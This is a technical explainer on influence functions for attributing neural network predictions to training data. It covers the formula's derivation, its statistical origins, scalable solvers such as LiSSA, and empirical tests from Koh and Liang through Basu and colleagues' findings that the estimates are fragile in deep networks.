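# The fall and revival of influence functions for explaining neural network predictions

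## What an influence function calculates

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, partly to check whether a single odd observation was dominating a result. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) proposed using it to trace a neural network's prediction back to the training data behind it. By 2020 other researchers had found that in deep networks the estimates often disagreed with the results of actually retraining the model. From 2022 researchers revived the method for large language models, redefining what it estimates and reducing the computation it needs.

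When a language model completes a sentence with the wrong date, or a spam filter lets a scam through, researchers may want to know which training examples produced that output. They use the term "training data attribution" for any method that scores training examples by their effect on a model's output, and they call the input and output under investigation the query.

Asking which training examples "produced" a prediction is vague. Koh and Liang made the question precise by asking how the prediction would differ if a given example had never been in the training set. One could instead search the training data for text that matches the output word for word, and tools exist that do this across trillions of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a match is evidence about whether the model repeated something it had memorized. But an example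 can also shape a prediction without sharing a phrase with it.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect on a prediction is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training again on everything else, and comparing the two models on the query. Each retraining measures the effect of only one example, so a training set of a million examples needs a million more training runs. An influence function replaces those runs with a calculation on the existing model.

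### From one example's weight to a formula

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the network with weights θ does on an example z. For classifiers and language models, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct output, so a higher loss means a lower probability. The goal of training is to find the weights θ₀ that minimize R(θ), the average loss over all n training examples.

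The average loss is like a landscape, with the trained model at the bottom of a valley. The gradient, written ∇, lists a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The gradient of the average loss is zero at θ₀, the bottom of the valley. The gradients of single examples usually aren't zero there, but they cancel out when averaged. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the weights move. The valley has steep walls in directions of high curvature and a nearly flat floor in directions of low curvature. A strictly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, which can have only one lowest point.

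The trick is to turn a yes-or-no matter (is the example in or out?) into a dial. Give example z a little extra weight ε in the average, and let θ(ε) be the model weights that minimize

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

(Here "weight" can mean either a parameter of the model or how much an example counts in the average.) When ε = 0, the solution is the original θ₀. Setting ε to −1/n makes the extra term exactly cancel z's share of the average, so θ(ε) is the model retrained without z, which is the result of leave-one-out retraining. The influence function estimates that result from how the model responds to a very small change in ε.

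Whatever ε is, the slope at the new minimum must be zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Call the shift in the model's weights Δ = θ(ε) − θ₀. For a small ε the shift is small, and a first-order expansion, which replaces a curve by its tangent, turns ∇R(θ(ε)) into ∇R(θ₀) + HΔ. The first of those two terms is zero, because θ₀ was already a minimum. In the other half of the equation, the gradient of z also changes slightly as the weights move, but ε multiplies that change. This makes it a small number times a small number, and the derivation drops it. What remains is HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) ≈ 0, or

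Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

Multiplying by the inverse matrix H⁻¹ does for matrices what dividing does for ordinary numbers. Setting ε to −1/n gives the estimated effect of removal on the weights, which is (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀). One step is left, from the weights to the query q. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by about the query's own gradient times the shift in the weights:

rise in query loss on removing z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

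The factor 1/n is the same for every example, so it does not affect their order. Leaving it out gives the influence score:

score = (query gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (training gradient).

Removing an example raises the query loss by about score/n. A positive score therefore means the example makes the queried output more likely, and a negative score means less likely.

Papers disagree on the sign of an influence value. Koh and Liang report the effect of giving an example more weight, which puts a minus sign in front of the same expression. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) follows them, so a positive value there marks a harmful example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of removing an example, as this report does, and attribute the flipped sign to this difference. The choice makes no substantive difference,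 but a reader who doesn't check which convention a paper uses can mistake the most helpful examples for the most harmful.

Without the inverse Hessian, the score would be the dot product of two gradients, which is large when the training example and the query pull the weights in the same direction. The inverse Hessian adjusts this product for how far the weights can move. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. If z's gradient lies along a direction of low curvature, the weights can move far in that direction without much increase in the loss on the rest of the data, so removing z has a large effect. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly has a gradient near zero, so its score will be near zero for any query unless the curvature is unusually low.

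### Five numbers

The smallest possible model has one weight, θ, which is its prediction for every example. The loss on an example z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)², and the training data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for an example z is θ − z, so at θ = 4 the example 10 has gradient −6. The second derivative is 1 for every example, so the Hessian is 1.

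When the 10 is removed, the formula gives an estimated shift in the weight of (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, is 2.5, so the actual shift is −1.5.

For a query at 5, the query gradient is 4 − 5 = −1. The score of the number 10 is (−1) × 1 × (−6) = 6, and the estimated rise in query loss is 6/5 = 1.2. In fact the loss goes from ½(4 − 5)² = 0.5 to ½(2.5 − 5)² = 3.125, a rise of 2.625. The same sums for the other four numbers give this:

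| Number removed | New mean | Score | Estimated rise in query loss | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | −3 | −0.6 | −0.469 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −2 | −0.4 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 4.25 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.219 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.625 |

The estimates all have the correct sign. The 10 pulls the guess up toward the query and so supports the query, while 1, 2 and 3 pull the guess away. The sizes are roughly right for the small numbers, but the estimate for the 10 is less than half the true value.

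The error comes from treating a large change as if it were tiny. One example out of five is a fifth of the data, but the formula makes two linear approximations. The first drops a product of two numbers assumed to be small. That product is not small here, and restoring it moves the shift from −1.2 to the correct −1.5. The second treats the query's loss as a line of slope −1, although it is a parabola. A shift of −1.5 along the line would raise the loss by 1.5, and the parabola's curvature adds another 1.125, for a total of 2.625.

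Both errors shrink with more data. If we copy the list a hundred times, giving 500 numbers with the same mean, and remove a single 10, the estimated rise in query loss is 0.012 and the actual rise is about 0.0121. The effect of one example shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, while the error shrinks faster, roughly as 1/n², at least when the model's size stays fixed as the data grows.

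Statisticians can correct the first of the two errors with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the data that remain after the removal. Here that curvature is 0.8, and −1.2 divided by 0.8 is exactly −1.5. Work on such corrections goes back to at least 1981, according to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025). The Newton step requires a different Hessian for every example removed. Second- and higher-order approximations also exist, but according to the same paper they lose efficiency and linearity, so the estimated effect of removing several examples is no longer the sum of their separate effects.

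### Where the idea came from

*The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), a Bell Laboratories memorandum, already contains the central idea. The ordinary jackknife measures how uncertain a statistic is by leaving out each observation in turn, recomputing the statistic, and seeing how much the results vary. Jaeckel proposed giving one observation slightly less weight instead, and taking the limit as the reduction goes to zero. For the five numbers above, the ordinary jackknife puts the variance of the mean at 2.5 and Jaeckel's version puts it at 2. The ratio of the two is 0.8, the same as the ratio of −1.2 to −1.5. Jaeckel proved, under smoothness conditions, that the two versions agree in large samples. The memorandum also covers estimates that solve an equation, such as a minimum found by setting the slope to zero. The result is minus the observation's gradient divided by the average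 second derivative, which is the formula for Δ per unit of ε in a model with one weight.

The name comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable despite a few bad observations. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) analyzed "essentially the first derivative of an estimator" to see how small changes in the data affect an estimate.

Others wanted to find the troublesome observations themselves. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, devised a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, warned that a fitted model may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationship between the variables. They used an empirical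 influence function to look for such cases in data from a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida. According to Koh and Liang, that work involved 24 data points and 10 weights. Exact answers can be computed at that size, and the older literature concentrated on those, or on describing the error where it had to approximate.

Statisticians have continued to use the approach. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2019) applies it to cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard techniques that refit a model many times on reweighted data. The method replaces these refits with a linear approximation to the effect of the weights.

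### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the loss has a unique minimum, so that "the model trained without z" refers to a single model. *Concept Influence* (2026) notes that the method inherits this assumption from classical robust statistics. The derivation also assumes that training has reached the minimum, where ∇R(θ₀) is zero. If training stops early, a nonzero gradient term remains in the equation, and further training would change the weights even if no example were reweighted. Finally, the curvature must be positive in every direction, so that H has an inverse and θ₀ is a minimum rather than a saddle point.

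Koh and Liang assume a strictly convex loss, which guarantees a unique minimum and positive curvature. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) makes a weaker assumption. It relies on the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus about when an equation defines one quantity as a smooth function of another. The theorem applies here if the loss has continuous second derivatives, a zero gradient, and an invertible Hessian. Barez and colleagues, who use the same theorem, add that a local minimum is enough, meaning a point lower than its surroundings but not necessarily the lowest of all. This is mathematically correct, but the formula then describes only how the model's current minimum would shift, and a fresh training run without z may end up in a different one.

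Flat directions arise easily. If a model uses two weights only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction, so infinitely many settings are equally good and the Hessian has no inverse. Nearly flat directions also cause problems. If the curvature is 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another, multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian scales it by 0.25 in the first direction and by 100 in the second, so noise in the second can dominate the score.

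The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. With λ = 0.1, the two multipliers become about 0.24 and 9. The steep direction's multiplier barely changes, and the flat direction no longer dominates. A large enough λ also outweighs any negative curvature. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) interprets damping as a penalty that keeps the weights close to where they were, and notes that λ is hard to choose without a clear ground truth to tune it against. The choice matters because a damped score measures something slightly different from the original, namely how the model would respond with that penalty in place.

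Linear regression and logistic regression, with a mild penalty on large weights, satisfy the assumptions without help. Deep networks usually break them.

### Measuring agreement with retraining

Researchers test influence scores against their definition by computing the scores for a number of training examples, removing those examples, retraining the model, and comparing the estimated changes with the actual ones. They usually summarize the comparison with a correlation coefficient, and the two common coefficients can give very different impressions of the same results.

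Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. It multiplies each pair's deviations from their averages, averages the products, and divides by the product of the two standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relationship. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on the values' ranks, so it measures only how similarly the two lists are ordered.

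The Pearson correlation between the last two columns of the table above is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is exactly 1, even though the estimate for the number 10 was less than half the true effect. Multiplying every estimate by ten would change neither coefficient. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the scores have the right pattern, but it doesn't show whether score/n is the right size.

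The two coefficients also treat outliers differently. Suppose another method still estimated the effect of the 10 at 1.2 but reversed the order of the other four, with 0 for the number 1 and −0.6 for the number 4. Spearman correlation would be zero, but Pearson correlation would still be 0.90 because the large, correctly placed value for the 10 contributes most of the sum.

Something like this happens with real models. Sindlinger and colleagues compared several ways of doing one approximate influence calculation on a language model, using 500,000 candidate sentences for each of four grammatical phenomena. The scores from one shortcut had a Pearson correlation of between 0.55 and 0.85 with those from the other methods, but a Spearman correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75. The study used just 16 pairs of queries per phenomenon, so the exact figures are only weak evidence. One would expect this gap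 if the methods broadly agreed about the few very large scores and disagreed about the many small ones. That may be tolerable for someone looking for the ten documents most responsible for an answer, but it is a more serious problem for someone predicting the effect of dropping a random half of the training data, where thousands of small effects add up.

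## The 2017 proposal and the evidence for it

Machine learning researchers made little use of influence functions before 2017, apart from some work on kernel methods, which predict by measuring how similar an input is to the training examples. Koh and Liang's paper brought the technique to neural networks and won the Best Paper Award at ICML 2017, one of the field's main conferences. Koh and Liang took the formula from statistics and contributed a way to compute it for models with many weights. They also ran experiments suggesting that the scores could stay useful when a model did not meet the assumptions behind them.

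### Computing influence without the Hessian

A model with p weights has a Hessian with p² entries. One of Koh and Liang's test models was a logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had 7,840 weights, one for each pairing of 784 pixels with ten digits. Its Hessian therefore has about 61 million entries, which a laptop can hold. The Hessian of a network with 25 million weights has 625 trillion.

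Computing the influence score, though, requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient g. This product, u = H⁻¹g, is a list of p numbers. Finding u is the same as solving Hu = g, and some methods solve such equations without computing H itself. They require only a way to multiply H by any given vector.

That multiplication turns out to be cheap. For any vector v, Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction v. One can estimate it from two gradients:

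Hv ≈ [∇R(θ + rv) − ∇R(θ)] / r, for a small number r.

Subtracting two nearly equal gradients loses precision, so Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, instead differentiated each line of the gradient computation. The result is exact and takes about as much work as a gradient. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, which publishes research explainers, timed the operation on three common architectures. It took two to three times as long as a gradient with one software library, and four to five times as long with another on two of the three architectures.

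Koh and Liang described two ways to compute u from these products. The older one, conjugate gradients, minimizes the bowl-shaped function ½uᵀHu − gᵀu. The function's slope is Hu − g, so its lowest point is the u that solves the equation. The method starts from a guess, picks a downhill direction d, and moves along d to the lowest point on that line. It then combines the new slope with d to get a new direction, chosen so that moving along it doesn't undo the minimization along d. Each round needs one Hessian-vector product.

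In exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients takes at most p rounds. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, pointed out that it usually makes good progress much sooner. But H is an average over all n training examples, so every round requires a pass through the whole training set. Using a fresh sample of examples in each round would take less computation, but Martens warned that the method works poorly when the matrix changes during the run, since each direction depends on the earlier ones.

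The other method tolerates sampling. Koh and Liang took it from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, who had designed it for training models and named it LiSSA. It rests on the geometric series. For any number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …

The same holds for a matrix whose curvature lies in that range in every direction. One can add up the series with a simple recursion, starting from u₀ = g:

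uⱼ = g + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁,

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the role of the number 1. With g = 1 and h = 0.5, the recursion gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, on its way to the correct answer of 2. LiSSA replaces H at each step with the Hessian of one training example drawn at random, or of a small batch. Each run is noisy, but the draws are independent, so the errors from sampling cancel on average. Averaging several runs reduces the noise.

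The table compares the computation required, ignoring constant factors. The number of examples in each batch is b. The last column is for the digit model, with 55,000 training images and b = 1.

| Method | Operations | Numbers stored | Digit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and invert H | np² + p³, once | p² | 3.9 trillion |
| Conjugate gradients | np per round | a few times p | 430 million per round |
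| LiSSA | bp per step | a few times p | 7,840 per step |

Five thousand steps of LiSSA would therefore cost less than a tenth of one round of conjugate gradients.

Choosing the right order of multiplication also reduces the computation. Since H is symmetric, one can multiply out the score from either end. Starting from the query means solving one equation for u for each query, after which each image's score is the dot product of u with that image's gradient. Starting from the training example would instead require solving a new equation for each of the 55,000 images.

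LiSSA's recursion diverges when the curvature h is too large. If h is 3, for example, it gives 1, −1, 3, −5 and so on. The user therefore has to scale the loss down until the largest curvature is in range. A safe scale can be calculated for linear models, but for other models Koh and Liang tuned it until the series converged. The recursion converges slowly in directions of low curvature. If h is 0.01, the answer is 100, and the recursion needs about 460 steps to get within 1% of it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps. In directions of negative curvature, the recursion does not converge unless the user adds enough damping.

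Agarwal and colleagues had analyzed LiSSA only for convex losses and models built on a linear function of the input. Later work explained its behavior more generally. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) shows that LiSSA is identical to stochastic gradient descent on the same bowl-shaped function that conjugate gradients minimizes. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) used that connection to show that the recursion can fail to converge if each step samples too few examples, even with the right scale. For an image classifier with 25 million weights, they recommended at least five images per step and 200 steps, assuming heavy damping and a form of the Hessian without negative curvature.

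A poor influence score can thus come from solving the equation inaccurately as well as from the formula itself. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that solving the equation more accurately can significantly improve attribution.

### How well the estimates matched retraining

Koh and Liang checked their scores against leave-one-out retraining on three kinds of model. For the logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. This was the easiest case, since the loss is convex and they trained with a method that gets very near the minimum. The model also had about seven training images for every weight, which also affects how closely the two match.

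In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) worked out how the error grows for logistic regression on idealized random data with n examples and p weights. When one example is removed, the typical error in the estimated weights is proportional to p^1.5/n², up to logarithmic factors, while the true shift is roughly proportional to √p/n. The relative error is therefore about p/n, so the estimates should be accurate only when examples far outnumber weights. Their proof assumes many more examples than the MNIST test had, though they expect the pattern to hold more widely.

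Experiments also show that influence functions can be inaccurate even for a convex model, despite the close match on MNIST. *Rescaled Influence Functions* fitted logistic regressions, with a mild penalty on large weights, to two datasets from the 2017 paper, one of dog and fish photographs and one of spam. The photograph model had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removing data, and became accurate on the photographs only under a strong penalty. In a separate test on trucks and cars, they also underestimated the effect of removing a single mislabeled image.

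The next test used a linear support vector machine, or SVM, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Its loss falls in a straight line as an example moves toward the correct side of the boundary, then turns a sharp corner and stays at zero. The second derivative is zero on both straight parts and doesn't exist at the corner. The formula therefore doesn't account for how close an example is to the corner, past which the example stops affecting the model, so the scores considerably overestimated the true effects.

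Koh and Liang kept the trained weights but rounded the corner in the loss when calculating influence, using the function t log(1 + exp((1 − m)/t)), where m measures how far an example is on the correct side of the decision boundary. A smaller t gives a sharper corner. They took one misclassified test image and retrained without each of the 100 most influential training images in turn. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 with t = 0.001 and 0.91 with t = 0.1, and other test images showed a similar trend. This was encouraging because many neural networks contain corners of the same kind. But a linear SVM's loss is convex, so the test could not show what happens when a loss has many minima.

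In the last test, Koh and Liang trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, on 10% of MNIST. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian had negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

Koh and Liang argued that incomplete training need not ruin the result. If the model is near a minimum but not at it, a Newton step taken after a small change in one example's weight moves the model by the usual influence term plus an amount that is the same for every example. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change the correlation between predicted and actual effects.

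However, the network was tiny, with 2,616 weights, a third as many as the logistic regression, because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. It also used a smooth activation function, which has no corners. After removing an example, the researchers continued training from the already trained weights (a warm start) rather than from the original initial weights (a cold start). A warm-started network will probably stay in the same valley of the loss, which is the situation the formula describes. The 0.86 is therefore evidence about how a trained model responds to further training without an example, but only weak evidence about what the model would have been had the example never existed, which was the question Koh and Liang had posed.

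Testing the most influential examples also made a high correlation easier to get, at least for the SVM. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, who later applied the method to language, observed that the 2017 estimates were less accurate for lower-ranked examples. One small network was weak evidence that the scores could be trusted in deep learning, and later tests on larger networks often gave much worse results.

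### What the scores were good for

Most of the paper's demonstrations used models that were convex in the weights being trained. In the clearest one, a logistic regression predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered 20,000 patients from more than 100 US hospitals, each with 127 features. Of the 24 children under ten, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been, leaving three readmitted out of four, and the retrained model wrongly predicted readmission for many children in the test set.

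Influence scores pointed to the cause of the errors. For a randomly chosen child whom the model had misjudged, the four remaining children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next examples. When the scores were calculated for the correct outcome, the child who wasn't readmitted had a strongly positive score and the other three had strongly negative ones. Reading the model's weights didn't reveal the cause, since 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child. An analyst who already suspected the age group could have found the problem by counting, but the scores pointed to it without that suspicion. However, the researchers had planted a single, extreme fault in this case.

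In a spam-filtering experiment repeated 40 times, Koh and Liang flipped the labels on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting the wrong labels. They ranked the emails by each one's influence on itself, an estimate of how much the loss on that email would rise if the model were trained without it. A mislabeled email tends to score highly because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. Checking the highest-scoring emails first repaired the dataset with fewer checks than choosing emails at random or starting with those that had the highest training loss.

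Each email is its own query in this use, so solving once per query no longer saves computation. Randomly flipped labels are probably also easier to find than the systematic errors in real data. For example, if users have marked every copy of a newsletter as spam, the copies reinforce one another's wrong label.

The dog and fish comparison looks most like an explanation of a deep network. Koh and Liang took Inception v3, a large image classifier, and an SVM that compares images by the distance between their pixels. They trained both on 900 photographs of each animal and chose one test photograph of a fish that both classified correctly. For the SVM, a training image's influence fell as its pixel distance from the test photograph grew. Nearby fish mostly helped the classification, and nearby dogs mostly hurt it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The two most helpful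 images suggested that it had learned the distinctive look of clownfish, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs.

The example showed that two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But Koh and Liang had frozen every layer of Inception except the last. As they noted, this is equivalent to fitting a logistic regression to features the network had already learned. The example therefore shows which photographs shaped the final layer's decision, but not which data enabled the network to recognize clownfish. Koh and Liang also reported an attack on this model that targeted one test image at a time. For 57% of the test images the model had classified correctly, an imperceptible change to a single training image was enough to flip the prediction.

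Koh and Liang wrote that the theory "breaks down" for non-convex and non-differentiable models, and claimed only that approximate scores could still provide valuable information in those cases. They hoped that looking at models through their training data would become a standard way to understand and debug them. They left open how to handle larger changes to the data, such as removing all the patients from one hospital, because the formula depends on the model not changing too much.

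### A first trial on language

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to BERT, an early transformer language model. They trained BERT to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). Success on a small image network did not guarantee success on BERT, so they first checked whether the method worked there.

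To limit computation, they froze the first eight of BERT's twelve layers, used only 10,000 training examples per task, and estimated influence with LiSSA, taking 2,500 steps with eight examples each. A single query still took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They chose the damping so that the recursion would converge in a reasonable time, not to make the scores more faithful to retraining.

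For each test example, they removed a tenth of the training data, retrained, and measured the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. They repeated this with five random seeds. The average changes were:

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive scores | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most negative scores | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
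| Scores nearest zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

Han and colleagues concluded that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT on these tasks. The examples with positive scores do seem to have mattered. The evidence for the negative scores is weaker, particularly for sentiment, where removing the examples with negative scores left confidence almost unchanged, while removing random examples lowered it slightly.

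The check is also much coarser than Koh and Liang's. It shows that a thousand high-scoring examples matter together, but not that any one score is right or that the ranking within the thousand is informative. The check didn't test a simpler way of choosing examples, such as taking those with the predicted label and the most similar text. Removing those might have lowered confidence too.

They then compared influence scores with saliency maps, which highlight the words in an input that most affect the prediction. For sentiment, the two largely agreed. Training examples that contained the most supportive word in the test sentence tended to have higher influence, and deleting that word from the test sentence changed the list of top examples more than deleting other words did. But for inference, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the list most, leaving 33% of the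 top ten examples in place, compared with 46% after deleting the most supportive word. Han and colleagues suggested that highlighting single words suits a task like sentiment, while inference depends on how words in two sentences relate, which may be easier to see from influential examples.

In one test example, BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary." The most influential training examples were about unrelated subjects, but in all of them the two sentences shared many words. This suggested that the model might be relying on word overlap rather than processing the passive voice.

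To measure this, they plotted each training example's influence score against its word overlap and fitted a quadratic curve. A large positive coefficient means that examples with strong influence in either direction tend to have high overlap. On a diagnostic set built so that the sentences always overlap, the average coefficient was about 0.0033, whether or not BERT predicted that the second sentence followed. On 50 ordinary examples it was 0.00065, so overlap seemed to matter much less. When the researchers inserted a negation into diagnostic sentences, the coefficient for overlap dropped from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the coefficient for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpreted this as two misleading cues competing.

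They wrote that finding a cue among the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

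## The finding that estimates were fragile

By 2020, Koh and Liang's network of 2,616 weights was still one of the few deep networks whose influence scores were known to match the results of retraining. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) applied the same test to other networks, ranging from one small enough for exact calculation to an image classifier with 25.5 million weights. They concluded that influence estimation is "quite fragile for a variety of deep networks".

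Critics have since used the word "fragile" for three separate complaints. Some say that the estimates are wrong because they don't match the results of retraining. Others say that the estimates are unstable because a slight change to the query or a different random start to training produces a different list of influential examples. Still others question retraining as the benchmark, since a mismatch proves little if retraining itself gives inconsistent results.

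### From 150 flowers to a million photographs

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, each with four measurements. At this size they could compute the exact Hessian, which ruled out solver error. They trained each network for 60,000 steps and took the test flower with the highest loss as the query. Then they removed training examples from the top-scoring sixth, one at a time, and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained weights, a warm start like the one in Koh and Liang's test.

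For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² to the training loss, which raises the curvature by 2λ in every direction. Without it the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to the formula. Damping raises the curvature only in the formula, while weight decay also applies during training and retraining. The estimate was therefore for a slightly different problem from the one solved in retraining, which may account for part of the drop in correlation.

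The estimates were less accurate for larger networks. As the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell with depth, and beyond five layers the formula poorly predicted even how far the weights would move. Stronger weight decay improved the estimates. In one example, raising λ from 0.03 to 0.075 lifted the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" then repeated the 2017 test on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the scores of the 100 most influential training images again closely matched the effects measured by retraining. The match was much worse for 100 images at the 30th percentile of scores, because their scores were so similar that small errors were enough to change their order. Results also depended on the query image, with Spearman correlations from 0.38 to 0.92 on the same network.

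The central experiment compared standard image classifiers on the full MNIST dataset and on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs in ten classes. For each network, Basu and colleagues chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They then retrained the network without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the Pearson correlations, with networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

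| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
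| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On MNIST, only the small network did well on both queries. CIFAR-10 gave better but uneven results. Basu and colleagues suggested that networks of similar depth have less excess capacity on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. CIFAR-10 has slightly fewer training images, so the networks can have less excess capacity only relative to the difficulty of the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the correlations for ResNet-18 were poor.

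The last test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues picked two queries at random, a kit fox and a gila monster. They removed each query's 50 most influential images one at a time, retraining for two epochs (passes through the data) after each removal. Both correlation coefficients were below 0.15 for both queries. The lists still looked partly sensible. The fox's list included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. A plausible list is therefore poor evidence that the scores predict the effects of removal.

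### Suspected causes

Basu and colleagues partly attributed the errors to the curvature of the loss. In the Iris networks, the curvature in the steepest direction rose with depth while the accuracy of the estimates fell, and stronger weight decay reversed both trends. But high curvature alone doesn't make the formula fail. The formula assumes that the slope of the loss changes linearly, which is true of an exactly quadratic loss however large its curvature. The approximation fails when the curvature changes between the old minimum and the new one, and the largest curvature is only a rough guide to how much it changes.

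Solver error may also have contributed to ResNet-50's poor results. On Iris, LiSSA's scores matched retraining only slightly less well than exact scores did, though the gap widened in deeper networks. Basu and colleagues described a version of LiSSA that draws one training example per step, which may be too few for it to converge. There were no exact scores for the large classifiers, so the experiment can't show how much the solver contributed.

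The choice of query mattered almost as much as the choice of network. For LeNet on MNIST, the correlation was 0.83 for the highest-loss query but only 0.28 for the median-loss query. This is probably because a good classifier is already almost certain about a typical test image, so the query's gradient is close to zero. Removing any one training example then barely changes the query's loss, and small disturbances can hide the effect.

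Finally, training may stop before the model reaches a minimum, and the model then keeps changing during retraining for reasons unrelated to the removed example. Basu and colleagues suspected this was part of the problem on ImageNet.

### How well the findings held up

The study covered many networks but collected little data on each. Two unrelated lists of 40 numbers have a correlation beyond ±0.31 about one time in twenty, so ResNet-50's correlation of 0.24 on MNIST is compatible with no relationship. The small network's 0.95 is far outside that range, so the two networks clearly differ on those queries. Smaller differences are less certain. On CIFAR-10, for example, VGG13's 0.67 and ResNet-50's 0.46 could easily differ by chance.

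Using only two queries per network is a more serious weakness because the results varied so much between queries. An additional check with eight queries on the small MNIST network gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91, and a similar check for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gave 0.15. These results support the contrast between small and large networks, but the study has no such check for most rows of the table.

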